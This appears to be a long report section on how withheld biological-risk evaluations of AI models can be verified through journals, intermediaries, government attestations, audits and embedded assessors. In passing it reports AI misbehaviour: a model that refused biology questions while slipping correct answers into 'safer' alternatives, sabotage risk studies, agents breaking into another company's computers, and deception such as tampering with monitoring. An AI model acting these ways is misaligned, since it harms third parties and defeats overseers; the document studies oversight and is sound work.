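The 2003 statement gave editors no procedure for publishing a paper while restricting part of it to approved readers. *Science* and *Nature* had reason to want one in 2012, when a plan to share the details of two H5N1 bird flu papers only with selected scientists failed and both papers appeared in full. Microsoft says the leadership of *Science* accepted the IBBIS scheme, and the company knows of no earlier case of a leading journal formally endorsing tiered access for an information hazard. The acceptance matters because a journal can refuse to publish, which gives authors a strong reason to make access workable.

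Editors can also push back against secrecy. The protein designer David Baker helped organise the workshop for which Horvitz prepared his case study. In a 2024 *Science* editorial, *Protein design meets biosecurity*, he and the geneticist George Church argued that publishers, funders and policymakers should discourage scientists from using biosecurity as an excuse not to share new methods. The referees of the Paraphrase paper applied similar pressure when they asked for the missing details.

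The simplest way to give referees confidential material is for the editor to send it with the manuscript as a separate file and leave that file out of the published version. Referees already promise to keep manuscripts confidential, but the usual submission systems let them download files, so copies end up on several personal computers. For more hazardous material, the editor can arrange a supervised viewing or ask an intermediary to give each referee temporary access.

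Referees are usually anonymous, so authors can't check whether a referee can be trusted with the files. The editor has to check, or find a third party that will do it without passing the names to the authors. IBBIS would have been an awkward choice for the Paraphrase paper because Alexanian works there and co-wrote the paper.

Referees' approval usually means that a few specialists, working from what the editor gave them, found the methods acceptable and the conclusion reasonable. They may not have rerun the code or opened the confidential file. Microsoft has said that the *Science* referees asked for withheld details, but it hasn't said what they then saw. Readers therefore can't tell whether any referee checked the 97% figure against the underlying data.

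A journal could fix this with a short note at the end of the paper. The note would list the kinds of withheld material that the referees inspected, say who chose the sample, and state which results they recalculated. It wouldn't have to name anyone. For an AI benchmark, it might say that two virologists each checked 60 randomly drawn questions against the answer key, and give the number of flaws they found. Readers would learn far more from such a note than from publication alone.

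Journals are too slow to vouch for a new AI model, and developers seldom ask them to. Companies publish system cards themselves, usually on the day of release. The Paraphrase paper appeared in *Science* ten months after its preprint. By then the design tools in the study were two years old, and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a co-author, wanted someone to repeat the work every six months. Refereeing makes more sense for a benchmark or trial method that developers will use on many models. Referees can check the test's questions and answers once, and readers of later system cards can rely on that check as long as the test has not changed.

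### Choosing between authors and an intermediary

The argument for an intermediary is strongest when the applicant is a critic. Suppose a researcher suspects that an AI company graded its model's answers too leniently and asks to see the transcripts. If the company decides, it can block a check on its own work by citing security. Outsiders can't tell whether that reason is genuine, so even an honest refusal looks self-serving. An intermediary with no stake in the grading has less reason to refuse, and people are more likely to believe it when it does.

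An organisation with dedicated funding and a named successor is also more likely than an individual researcher to answer a request in ten years' time. Researchers change jobs, and the contact address on the BioDisclose paper is a personal email account. If its owner stops answering, there may be nobody left to handle requests. An organisation can also reuse what it learns. Alexanian says IBBIS is already talking to others who hold hazardous data about a similar process, and Wittmann hopes the example will spare them the year and a half his own team spent.

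Authors know the material and can explain an odd result to an applicant in a single email, whereas a committee may have to ask them first. Running their own scheme also takes little time or money when requests are rare. A written policy with clear criteria may be enough for a benchmark like the Virology Capabilities Test, whose owner left out the most dangerous material and does not sell the models being tested.

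When an intermediary handles requests, one small committee decides instead of the authors. If the committee is too cautious or misunderstands an unusual request, the applicant has no one else to ask. The problem grows as more teams deposit their files with the same organisation, because a single refusal policy could then deny an applicant much of the evidence in a field. An intermediary for evaluation material could adopt the deadlines and right of appeal that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed for pathogen data.

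The intermediary may also have close ties to the authors. IBBIS's technical lead co-wrote the Paraphrase paper, and the lead author's employer endowed the access scheme. Other authors work for firms with a commercial interest in the files. RTX BBN Technologies, for example, makes screening software, and the middle tier records what the screening tools missed. A rival firm that wanted those records, or a scientist who wanted to challenge the paper, would have to apply to IBBIS. None of this suggests that the committee has treated anyone unfairly, and its stated policy favours granting requests, but a refused applicant would have reason to wonder whether the decision was impartial.

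Some of these problems have simple remedies. Co-authors can stay out of decisions about their own paper. The intermediary can publish how many requests it receives and refuses each year and how long it takes to decide, which would reveal a committee that rarely approves anyone. It can also refer disputed refusals to someone outside. The journal's editors are an obvious choice, since they agreed to publish on the understanding that qualified readers could get the files, and they can attach a public notice to the paper if those readers can't.

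An intermediary can release only what the authors deposit. It can't know about a test run that a company never deposited, which may be the run that a critic of the company's safety claims most wants to see.

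## Having a government institute inspect the material and vouch for it

A developer that won't send its test questions to outsiders can still let one trusted body read them and report publicly on what it finds. A signed public statement by someone who has seen withheld material is called an attestation. Readers never see the material, so they can judge only the statement and the people who made it. The usual candidates are government bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

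### The attestation rule in STREAM

Under STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, graders score a model report on up to 28 criteria, giving one point, half a point or nothing for each. A developer that withheld a hazardous detail would otherwise lose points, so McCaslin and colleagues let the developer omit it without penalty on two conditions. The report must confirm that the developer gave that specific detail to an independent party, such as an AI security institute, and the independent party must provide a statement about it.

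They single out two criteria for which developers are likely to need the rule. Criterion 3(ii) covers safeguards, including any attempts by testers to bypass them. Describing the methods could help an attacker, so the developer may leave them out if at least one third party has them. Criterion 3(iii) covers elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. Sometimes only sensitive details could prove that the testers tried hard enough, in which case the developer should have a third party attest to their rigour. Developers may use the rule for other criteria if they reasonably believe that publishing a detail would harm the public. For sample test questions, under criterion 1(iii), redaction is enough. The developer can black out the pathogen and the technique, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is.

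The paper includes model answers from an imaginary developer. In the answer for criterion 6(i), the developer rates its AI model as medium risk, partly because of tests on 12 threat scenarios that it considers too hazardous to describe. Readers can't assess those tests, so the developer adds that six US government biosecurity experts reviewed its methods in detail. The experts agreed that the tests covered the most important capabilities, and used the results, including the unpublished ones, to confirm the risk rating.

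A weakness of the example is that the developer reports what the experts thought. Readers don't learn who the experts were, which files they read or whether any of them had doubts. A paraphrase by the company under review is a poor substitute for the third-party statement that the rule calls for.

Another model answer, for criterion 6(ii), gives the institutes a task that requires less trust. Before testing, the developer sends the UK and US institutes a list of five possible findings and says that any three would justify a higher risk rating. The list includes a score above the human expert average on at least two benchmarks and an improvement of at least 30 percentage points among novices who use the model. An institute can later compare the dated list with the published results and confirm, without any biological judgment, that the developer didn't change the threshold.

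The rule has gaps. The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks but not red-teaming or uplift studies, which can produce equally hazardous transcripts and plans. Graders count only what is in the model report, so on a strict reading a statement on an institute's own website earns no credit unless the developer reproduces it there. The standard also assesses how tests are reported, not how good they are, so a report on a bad test can score full marks. McCaslin and colleagues' template for the rest of the report has no space for an attestation.

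### Whether developers have used the rule

Reed and colleagues compared three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. Two of the three authors separately graded most of the tests and noted the passages behind each grade, but only one did the initial grading of the Gemini report. All three then met to settle disagreements, deciding a few by majority vote. They sent their grades to the companies for comment before finalising them.

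Grades varied within a single report as well as between companies. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test, but 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

Reed and colleagues gave credit for an omitted detail if the developer said it was sensitive and supplied an attestation, but they mention no report that earned credit this way. None of the three reports earned even half a point for elicitation, one of the two criteria where McCaslin and colleagues recommend attestation, so any attestation there fell short of the minimum. All three reports came out before STREAM did, so the developers can't be blamed for not following the rule. Reed and colleagues suspect that developers withhold elicitation details because the details could help attackers or are commercially valuable. In either case, Reed and colleagues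 recommend giving the full details to an independent party that can check them against best practice and publish its verdict.

A reader looking for an attestation in a more recent system card can check for the type of detail omitted, the name of the body that received it, and a statement from that body. Other kinds of outside review are easy to mistake for an attestation. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its own questions, and MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1. Both reviews are useful, but neither organization was vouching for a developer's private test material.

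### A weak and a strong attestation

The earlier example of a private 300-item benchmark, on which the model scored 62% against a threshold of 75%, shows how much the wording matters. A weak attestation might read:

> The Institute reviewed the developer's biological evaluation in confidence. We found the methods appropriate and the conclusion reasonable.

An official could sign this after an hour with a slide deck or after a month with the complete files, and readers couldn't tell which. A strong attestation of the same result might read:

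> The developer claims that its model scores below 75% on a private benchmark of 300 virology questions. For ten working days we had all the questions, the answer key and the model's marked answers. We recalculated the score and got 62%, as the developer had. The developer published a hash of the benchmark file on 2 March, and on 5 March we drew 60 questions using a public source of random numbers. Two virologists with no ties to the developer checked the answer key for those questions. They agreed that one answer was wrong. One of them thought a second was wrong too, and they did not resolve this. We also ran the full benchmark with our own prompts on a version of the model without trained refusals, which scored 66%. If only one of the 60 answers is wrong, we can say with 95% confidence that correcting the whole key would leave this score below 75%, but we cannot say so if two are wrong.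 We did not see the developer's other biological tests or assess whether this benchmark predicts real misuse. The developer checked this statement for hazardous details but could not change our findings.

The dispute over a single question matters because of the sampling limits worked out earlier. A score of 66% is 198 right answers out of 300. If one item in a random sample of 60 is flawed, at most 21 of the 300 are flawed, at 95% confidence. Even if correcting each of them gave the model another point, it would have 219 right answers, or 73%. If two items in the sample are flawed, the limit rises to 28, which allows 226 right answers, or 75.3%. The developer's own score seemed to leave a margin of 13 percentage points, but the institute's check reduces it to two points or to nothing, depending on which virologist is right.

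The institute could probably settle the matter by checking another 60 questions. If it found no more flaws, the limit would fall from 28 to 13 even on the stricter virologist's count, and the highest possible score would be 70.3%. An institute could omit all of this from the weak attestation without stating anything false.

The strong version fits on one page and contains nothing that would help an attacker. The table lists what an institute should state, and what readers can't rule out if it doesn't.

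| What the institute should state | What readers can't rule out otherwise |
|---|---|
| What material it saw, and for how long | It read only a summary |
| Who drew the sample, and how | The developer chose its best questions |
| Which checks it made | It read the files but tested nothing |
| Where its reviewers disagreed | One reviewer had a doubt that would change the result |
| What it did not see or judge | The developer kept a worse result from it |
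| Who could edit the statement | The developer removed criticism |

### What the two institutes do

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It tests AI models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them.

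NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies may join the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time this was published, some on models not yet released. NIST did not list the models or say how many of the evaluations concerned biology.

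These evaluations provide independent evidence about a model, but they do not vouch for the developer's own tests. The earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The new ones also support information-sharing, but NIST's announcement mentions no duty to inspect a developer's private benchmark or publish a verdict on it. Developers already share some evaluation details with government institutes, so an institute may hold the material that readers want checked without having published anything about it.

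FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that CAISI developed with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses. Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. The public can see these results but not the data, which the partners keep private so that developers can't train models on it. Scale's head of policy said he could not share details of any other work with CAISI.

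Anyone who doubts DualChem's answer key is therefore in the same position as someone who doubts OpenAI's. A government benchmark also needs outside checking, and CAISI can't provide that for a test it helped build.

NIST also runs a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that includes a task group on chemical and biological security. The agency has not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

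The UK AI Security Institute signed a similar testing agreement with Microsoft, as Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports. The institute also publishes some of its methods, including Inspect, an open-source framework for running tests, and a July 2025 protocol for elicitation experiments. In an attestation, the institute could list which of the protocol's steps a developer followed and which it skipped, instead of calling the developer's elicitation "rigorous". Readers could then look up the steps.

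An institute may also be able to check some results without holding the sensitive files. In March 2026, CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Such methods could suit a developer that fears leaks, but a virologist still has to read a question to judge whether its answer is right.

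### Working with classified knowledge

CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified environments. For biology, this means tests can involve people who may know why past weapons programmes failed or what a particular group is trying to do now. A virologist without clearance can tell whether a model's advice is correct, but a cleared specialist may also be able to tell whether it solves the problem that stopped a real attacker. Classified work also takes place in secure buildings, and staff who leak can go to prison.

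Governments can share some of this knowledge without publishing it. According to FedScoop, the US Department of Homeland Security has suggested training outside model evaluators to recognise chemical, biological and nuclear threats, including specific high-risk materials. The evaluators would first have to pass a background check or get a security clearance.

The drawback is that nobody without clearance can examine the reasoning. If officials conclude from classified facts that a model is dangerous, they may be unable to tell the developer's staff why. The staff then can't point out mistakes, such as a misread transcript, and may not know what to fix. University researchers can't repeat the assessment, and foreign experts usually can't take part.

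Classification can also distort an uplift study. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run such studies, and some warned against recruiting only participants with security clearances. Cleared participants may know much more about the subject than the novices they are meant to represent, so the study could misjudge how much a model helps a novice.

A sensible institute would keep the classified part of the review as small as possible. Checking the arithmetic, the answer key and the sample requires no classified information, so uncleared reviewers can do it and publish their findings in full. Cleared specialists can then compare the model's answers with what they know about real threats. They might publish only that they read 40 transcripts and found nothing that changed the conclusion. Readers would have to trust that statement, but they could still judge the rest of the attestation.

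The US government has gone further with cyber risks. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified process for deciding which models have advanced cyber capabilities. The government then asks developers of those models for up to 30 days' access before the models go to selected partners. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

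Liu proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. An extra assessor would take time and resources, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The order doesn't cover biology, but the same division of roles would suit a classified biological review. However, the centers would not be independent of the government, which funds them.

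### Whether a state body is the natural verifier

The case for a government institute is that it can clear its staff to see secrets, has legal authority and doesn't sell AI models. A private auditor may also have no AI models to sell, but it lacks the other two advantages. But clearances matter only for checks that involve classified knowledge. A university virologist can check an answer key as well as a government virologist can, and may be more willing to criticise it in public.

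A state can punish leaks, but CAISI's access to models is voluntary, and the center has no permanent legal standing. Members of Congress had drafted bills to change that, but none had passed when the May agreements were signed. An institute that developers can shut out has a reason to stay on good terms with them, since they could respond to a blunt attestation by withholding the next model.

Developers also have reasons to cooperate. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all take part, so if one withdrew, people would ask why. A developer that omits sensitive details without an attestation also loses points under STREAM. This pressure works only if the public can see who cooperates, so an institute should publish which developers have shown it their private test material and which have refused.

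A government institute has the advantage of having no commercial stake, but governments have other interests. CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and the agreements are also meant to inform the government about international competition in AI. Officials who want American companies to win that competition may not welcome evidence that a leading American model is dangerous.

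A government may also be in a dispute with the company its institute is assessing. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Around that time, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, became director of CAISI and was forced out after four days. White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. If CAISI had given a verdict on one of Anthropic's biological results that spring, a sceptic could have attributed a harsh verdict to the dispute, or a favourable one to an attempt to end it.

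Political direction also shows in the center's name. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By then, President Trump had ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes how NASA's leaders pushed staff to adopt the term quickly. The new name shows how quickly a president's preferences can reach a technical agency, although Tom's Hardware judged that the center's core work stayed largely the same after the 2025 renaming.

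The best protection against political pressure is a specific attestation. A minister can press an official to call a method "appropriate" because the word has no fixed meaning. To change "one wrong answer in 60", the minister would have to persuade two virologists to sign a false count, or overrule them and hope they stay quiet. Longer fixed terms for directors and a legal basis for the institute would also help, but they require legislation.

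A more basic objection is that if an institute keeps its methods confidential, the public has to trust two closed organisations instead of one. The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not release the document, the measures or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so if officials announced that a model had passed, the public would not know what the tests required.

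Two closed organisations can be better than one if their interests differ, because both would have to make the same mistake or tell the same lie for a false claim to go unchallenged. The advantage shrinks when both want the model released. An institute can partly make up for this by publishing its methods and letting a second body recheck a random sample of its attestations. It can do this while keeping the files confidential as far as freedom of information law allows.

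A national institute's attestation may also do little to convince people abroad. People in Brazil or India use American models, but they have no vote in the United States and no access to classified reviews there. A joint statement by two governments would help. In one of the STREAM model answers, the developer takes an internal dispute over its risk rating to both the UK and US institutes, which jointly recommend what to do. However, the two countries are close allies, and some readers will see their agreement as a single opinion. An institute from a country with no leading AI company would be more independent, but it would probably have fewer cleared specialists, and developers would have less reason to give it access.

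## Using accredited or embedded auditors

A journal referee or government institute usually judges the files a developer provides. An auditor starts with the developer's conclusion, such as that a model needs no extra biological safeguards, and checks whether everything the company knows, including the results of unreported tests, supports it.

The invented developer's model scored 62% on a private benchmark, against a threshold of 75%. A referee could check the questions, answer key and arithmetic and find nothing wrong. An auditor with access to the company's records might learn that a version without trained refusals scored 74%, that the threshold had been 70% until the week before the test, and that a staff biologist had objected in writing to the change. Few readers would then find the 62% reassuring, even though it is correct.

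### Auditing a whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for such audits. It proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims. They would also examine each company as a whole, because a correct finding about one model can still mislead people about the company.

A safety claim about a model's biological risk can fail even if the model passed its tests. A company may test its public model while a customer uses a variant with weaker guardrails, or it may loosen a filter after the test. A model that refuses a biological question in a chat window may help with the same problem when software connects it to tools and gives it a long task. A thief who copies the model can also run it without the filters that the safety claim depends on.

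Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; anything the company conceals | Now |
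| AAL-2 | Months; test logs, decision records, interviews, some access to the model's internals | Selective reporting of good results; sloppy practice | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
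| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. For withheld biological results, the step between those two levels matters most because an AAL-2 auditor has to see at least some of the private test items. An AAL-1 auditor runs its own tests and accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, while an AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations to confirm that staff ran them as described.

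Sampling has limits here too. If the company made 40 test runs and the auditor inspects 10 at random, the auditor has a one in four chance of picking the awkward 74% run. An auditor can improve the odds by asking for a list of all 40 runs with their scores, which contains no hazardous biology, but the company could leave a run off the list. Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking a company's use of computing power to detect large hidden training runs. A 300-question test uses too little computing power to stand out, so for biology the auditor would depend more on interviews and on staff willing to report an omission.

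Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from more demand for audits. The paper nonetheless acknowledges that AAL-3 looks very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible.

### Access for a single evaluation

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower scheme, with three levels of access for an outside evaluator testing one model. The levels combine access to the model with information about it.

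At AL1, the evaluator can prompt the model and read its answers, and gets minimal information. That may be enough for a minor update. At AL2, the evaluator also gets substantial information and limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Charnock and colleagues suggest this level for models much more capable than their predecessors. At AL3, the evaluator gets comprehensive information and full access to the internals, and can retrain the model. This level suits a step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

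The information an evaluator receives can include the developer's own test results and details of its safeguards, which help the evaluator spot badly set thresholds. But most of it is about the model, so an evaluator might learn how the developer ran its biological benchmark and what the model scored without seeing the answer key.

The length of auditors' access is a separate part of the scheme. Auditors currently get anything from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run an existing set of questions, but probably not to write new ones or investigate an odd result.

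The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Payment must not depend on the result, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Evaluators choose their own methods, and readers should be told who the evaluators were, what they examined, and what limits the developer placed on access and publication. AEF-1 also requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", and how much access is sufficient depends on the question. An evaluator hired to measure a model's biological ability can ask for a version without safeguards, but has no obvious claim to the developer's private test unless it was also hired to verify the developer's score. The scope therefore needs to name the developer's own evaluations before work begins.

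### What outside reviewers have seen

SecureBio's pre-release work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is an example of outside testing in biology. Besides running its own tests, SecureBio (2026) had three specialists question two versions of the model for about 22 hours. It published the scores and descriptions of the tests, but not the test items. When it quoted the model, it replaced hazardous phrases with neutral descriptions in brackets, an easy form of redaction that others could copy.

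The transcripts showed that on some tasks the model refused at first, then offered a "safer" alternative that included correct answers to the original question. In one planning task it did this in every run and still earned points. The scores alone would have hidden this behavior, and a developer that reported only the model's refusal rate would have made it look safer than it was.

This still wasn't an audit of OpenAI's safety claim, because SecureBio didn't examine the company's private tests or its reasons for releasing the model. It's also unclear from SecureBio's account whether OpenAI could edit or block publication.

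METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has come closer to an audit. Anthropic publishes risk reports, each arguing that a particular danger from its models is low. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and full drafts. It did so again for a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers saw five withheld passages, a draft of an internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

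METR judged the redactions by asking four questions: what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reason was right, whether the company's interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It concluded that publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much about the risk, although Anthropic could release part of one. It also found that a passage withheld as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. The same questions would work for a redacted biological section if a biologist helped to answer them.

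Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its own published experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill at hidden sabotage. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's review, and METR could say publicly if it did. METR reworded one minor point for this reason. Because the process was a pilot, Anthropic could also veto the whole review, but it let METR say from the start that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

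A later outside review corrected a developer's claim. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It wrote that none of them thought the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five had at first answered otherwise, and that one of the five never directly answered the question even after Anthropic followed up. The lowest option in the survey was a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%. METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate, but agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence from outside the report.

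METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in the same February report, and says it lacks the relevant expertise. A reader who knows only that METR reviewed the Anthropic risk report could easily assume that someone independent had checked those sections.

Anthropic has also let some of its reports go without such a review. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 edition, that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested one but had not.

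### Working inside the company

An embedded assessor works temporarily at the developer's offices, with access to its systems, documents and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early cases. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. The assessors could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

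Neither case involved biology, and the paper deals mainly with the risks of AI systems that developers use internally. But the arrangement would suit biological material well, because an assessor could read an answer key on a company computer, question the person who wrote it, and leave without a copy. The assessor could also follow up surprises more easily. If a transcript mentioned a test that was missing from the system card, the assessor could ask about it the same afternoon.

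Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details but not unwelcome findings, and the assessors would say whether the missing details affected their conclusions. If the developer refused a request for information, it would have to tell the assessors why.

They suggest giving assessors the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as intended. Only the first comparison is much use for biology, because a careful company would probably keep its most hazardous biological files from most of its staff, including senior researchers in other fields. Agreements that promise "employee-like" access should therefore define it as the access given to a member of the biosecurity team.

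The main criticism of embedding is that assessors work on the company's terms. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, fear that embedded evaluators will ask the questions that developers find important. They also report early tension over who controls publication. The criticism has some merit, but an assessor without inside access has little chance of finding an unreported test. Publishing the terms of access would let readers judge how independent the assessors were.

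### What the law and the pledges require

Until recently, outside review depended almost entirely on the developer's consent. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes how its members arrange outside assessments "where appropriate". Several governments have since acted, but as of October 2026 none of their main measures clearly entitles anyone to see a developer's private biological tests.

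| Measure | What it does | Does it give a right to see biological evaluation material? |
|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Signatories use qualified independent evaluators and give them "appropriate" access, information and time | Not clearly, because the code does not define "appropriate" |
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 | Possibly, for the auditor, where the material is needed to check compliance |
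| California SB 813 (September 2026) | The state can designate independent verification organisations | No; developers need not use one |
| California AB 1405 (September 2026) | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | No |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Signatories agree to have an external auditor | No; the accord is voluntary |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges (September 2026) | The companies will host embedded assessors | No; access depends on the company |

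The EU code recognises three standards of appropriate access: best practice, the state of the art, and "more innovative" methods. In their paper on access levels, Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. An evaluator who wanted an answer key could cite this interpretation, but it isn't binding, and a developer could reply that AL1 is enough.

Illinois comes closest to a right of inspection because its audits are compulsory. But the auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section", as Charnock and colleagues quote the law. One requirement is that the developer publish a description of how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risk. An auditor could confirm that the company did what it described without assessing the quality of its virology questions, and a vague description would be especially easy to satisfy.

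California's SB 813 creates a supply of approved verifiers but does not require anyone to hire them. Six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for a board committee and internal controls, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues think this kind of self-regulation could devalue independent verification. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised employee-like access. Either company could withdraw its promise or exclude biology from it.

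The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would impose a stronger requirement: very large developers would have to undergo an assessment by a licensed verifier every six months. Whether verifiers would see the withheld biological risk materials depends on details such as who settles disputes over access.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure for such disputes. Before testing, the verifier writes down its question, its methods and the evidence it needs. An oversight body checks that the request is proportionate. If the company objects, it must offer an alternative, and an arbitrator makes a binding decision. For a biological answer key, the company might offer a supervised viewing of 60 random items instead of the whole file. The arbitrator could use the earlier sampling calculations to decide whether 60 is enough.

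If the verifier still can't get what it needs, Kalkar and colleagues say it should report that the evidence is insufficient. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without adequate justification. A developer that withheld its transcripts for no good reason would then fare worse than one whose transcripts showed a few mistakes. This gives developers a stronger incentive to grant access, but unless someone competent can tell a real information hazard from an excuse, auditors will punish companies for being careful.

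Even a successful audit would not let most readers examine the withheld material themselves. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the company and the oversight body receive the full findings, and the public gets a statement of the audit's scope, result and limitations. A university virologist who doubted a particular answer would still need to use one of the request schemes to check it.

### Who would accredit auditors, and in what biology

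Kalkar and colleagues find that the criteria and institutions for certifying AI evaluators do not yet exist. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies. A government would approve the overseer's standards, and the overseer could revoke an auditor's credentials. A separate accreditation programme would test general competence and offer specialist endorsements, including one in biosecurity.

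Kalkar and colleagues are open to either a government agency or a private body licensing auditors, as long as it does not carry out evaluations itself. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would make CAISI mainly responsible for licensing, but CAISI tests models and so would not meet this condition. Kalkar and colleagues also want each approval to cover a defined kind of work, so that a firm approved to assess cyberattacks could not use that approval to audit biology.

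Neither paper sets out what an auditor should know about biology, but the work suggests that someone on the team must be able to find errors in an answer key, recognise when a refusal reveals part of the answer, and notice if a threat model omits an obvious route. Many of the tests concern laboratory troubleshooting, so a doctorate in a neighbouring field or experience of biosecurity policy is unlikely to be enough without hands-on laboratory experience. The team also needs someone who understands how to get the best performance from a model in testing, and few people have both skills.

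An exam would be more informative than a list of qualifications. Kalkar and colleagues recommend the proficiency tests that forensic laboratories use, with dummy cases mixed into ordinary work where possible. In biology, an examiner could plant wrong answers in a set of harmless questions, so that candidates who fail never see anything dangerous.

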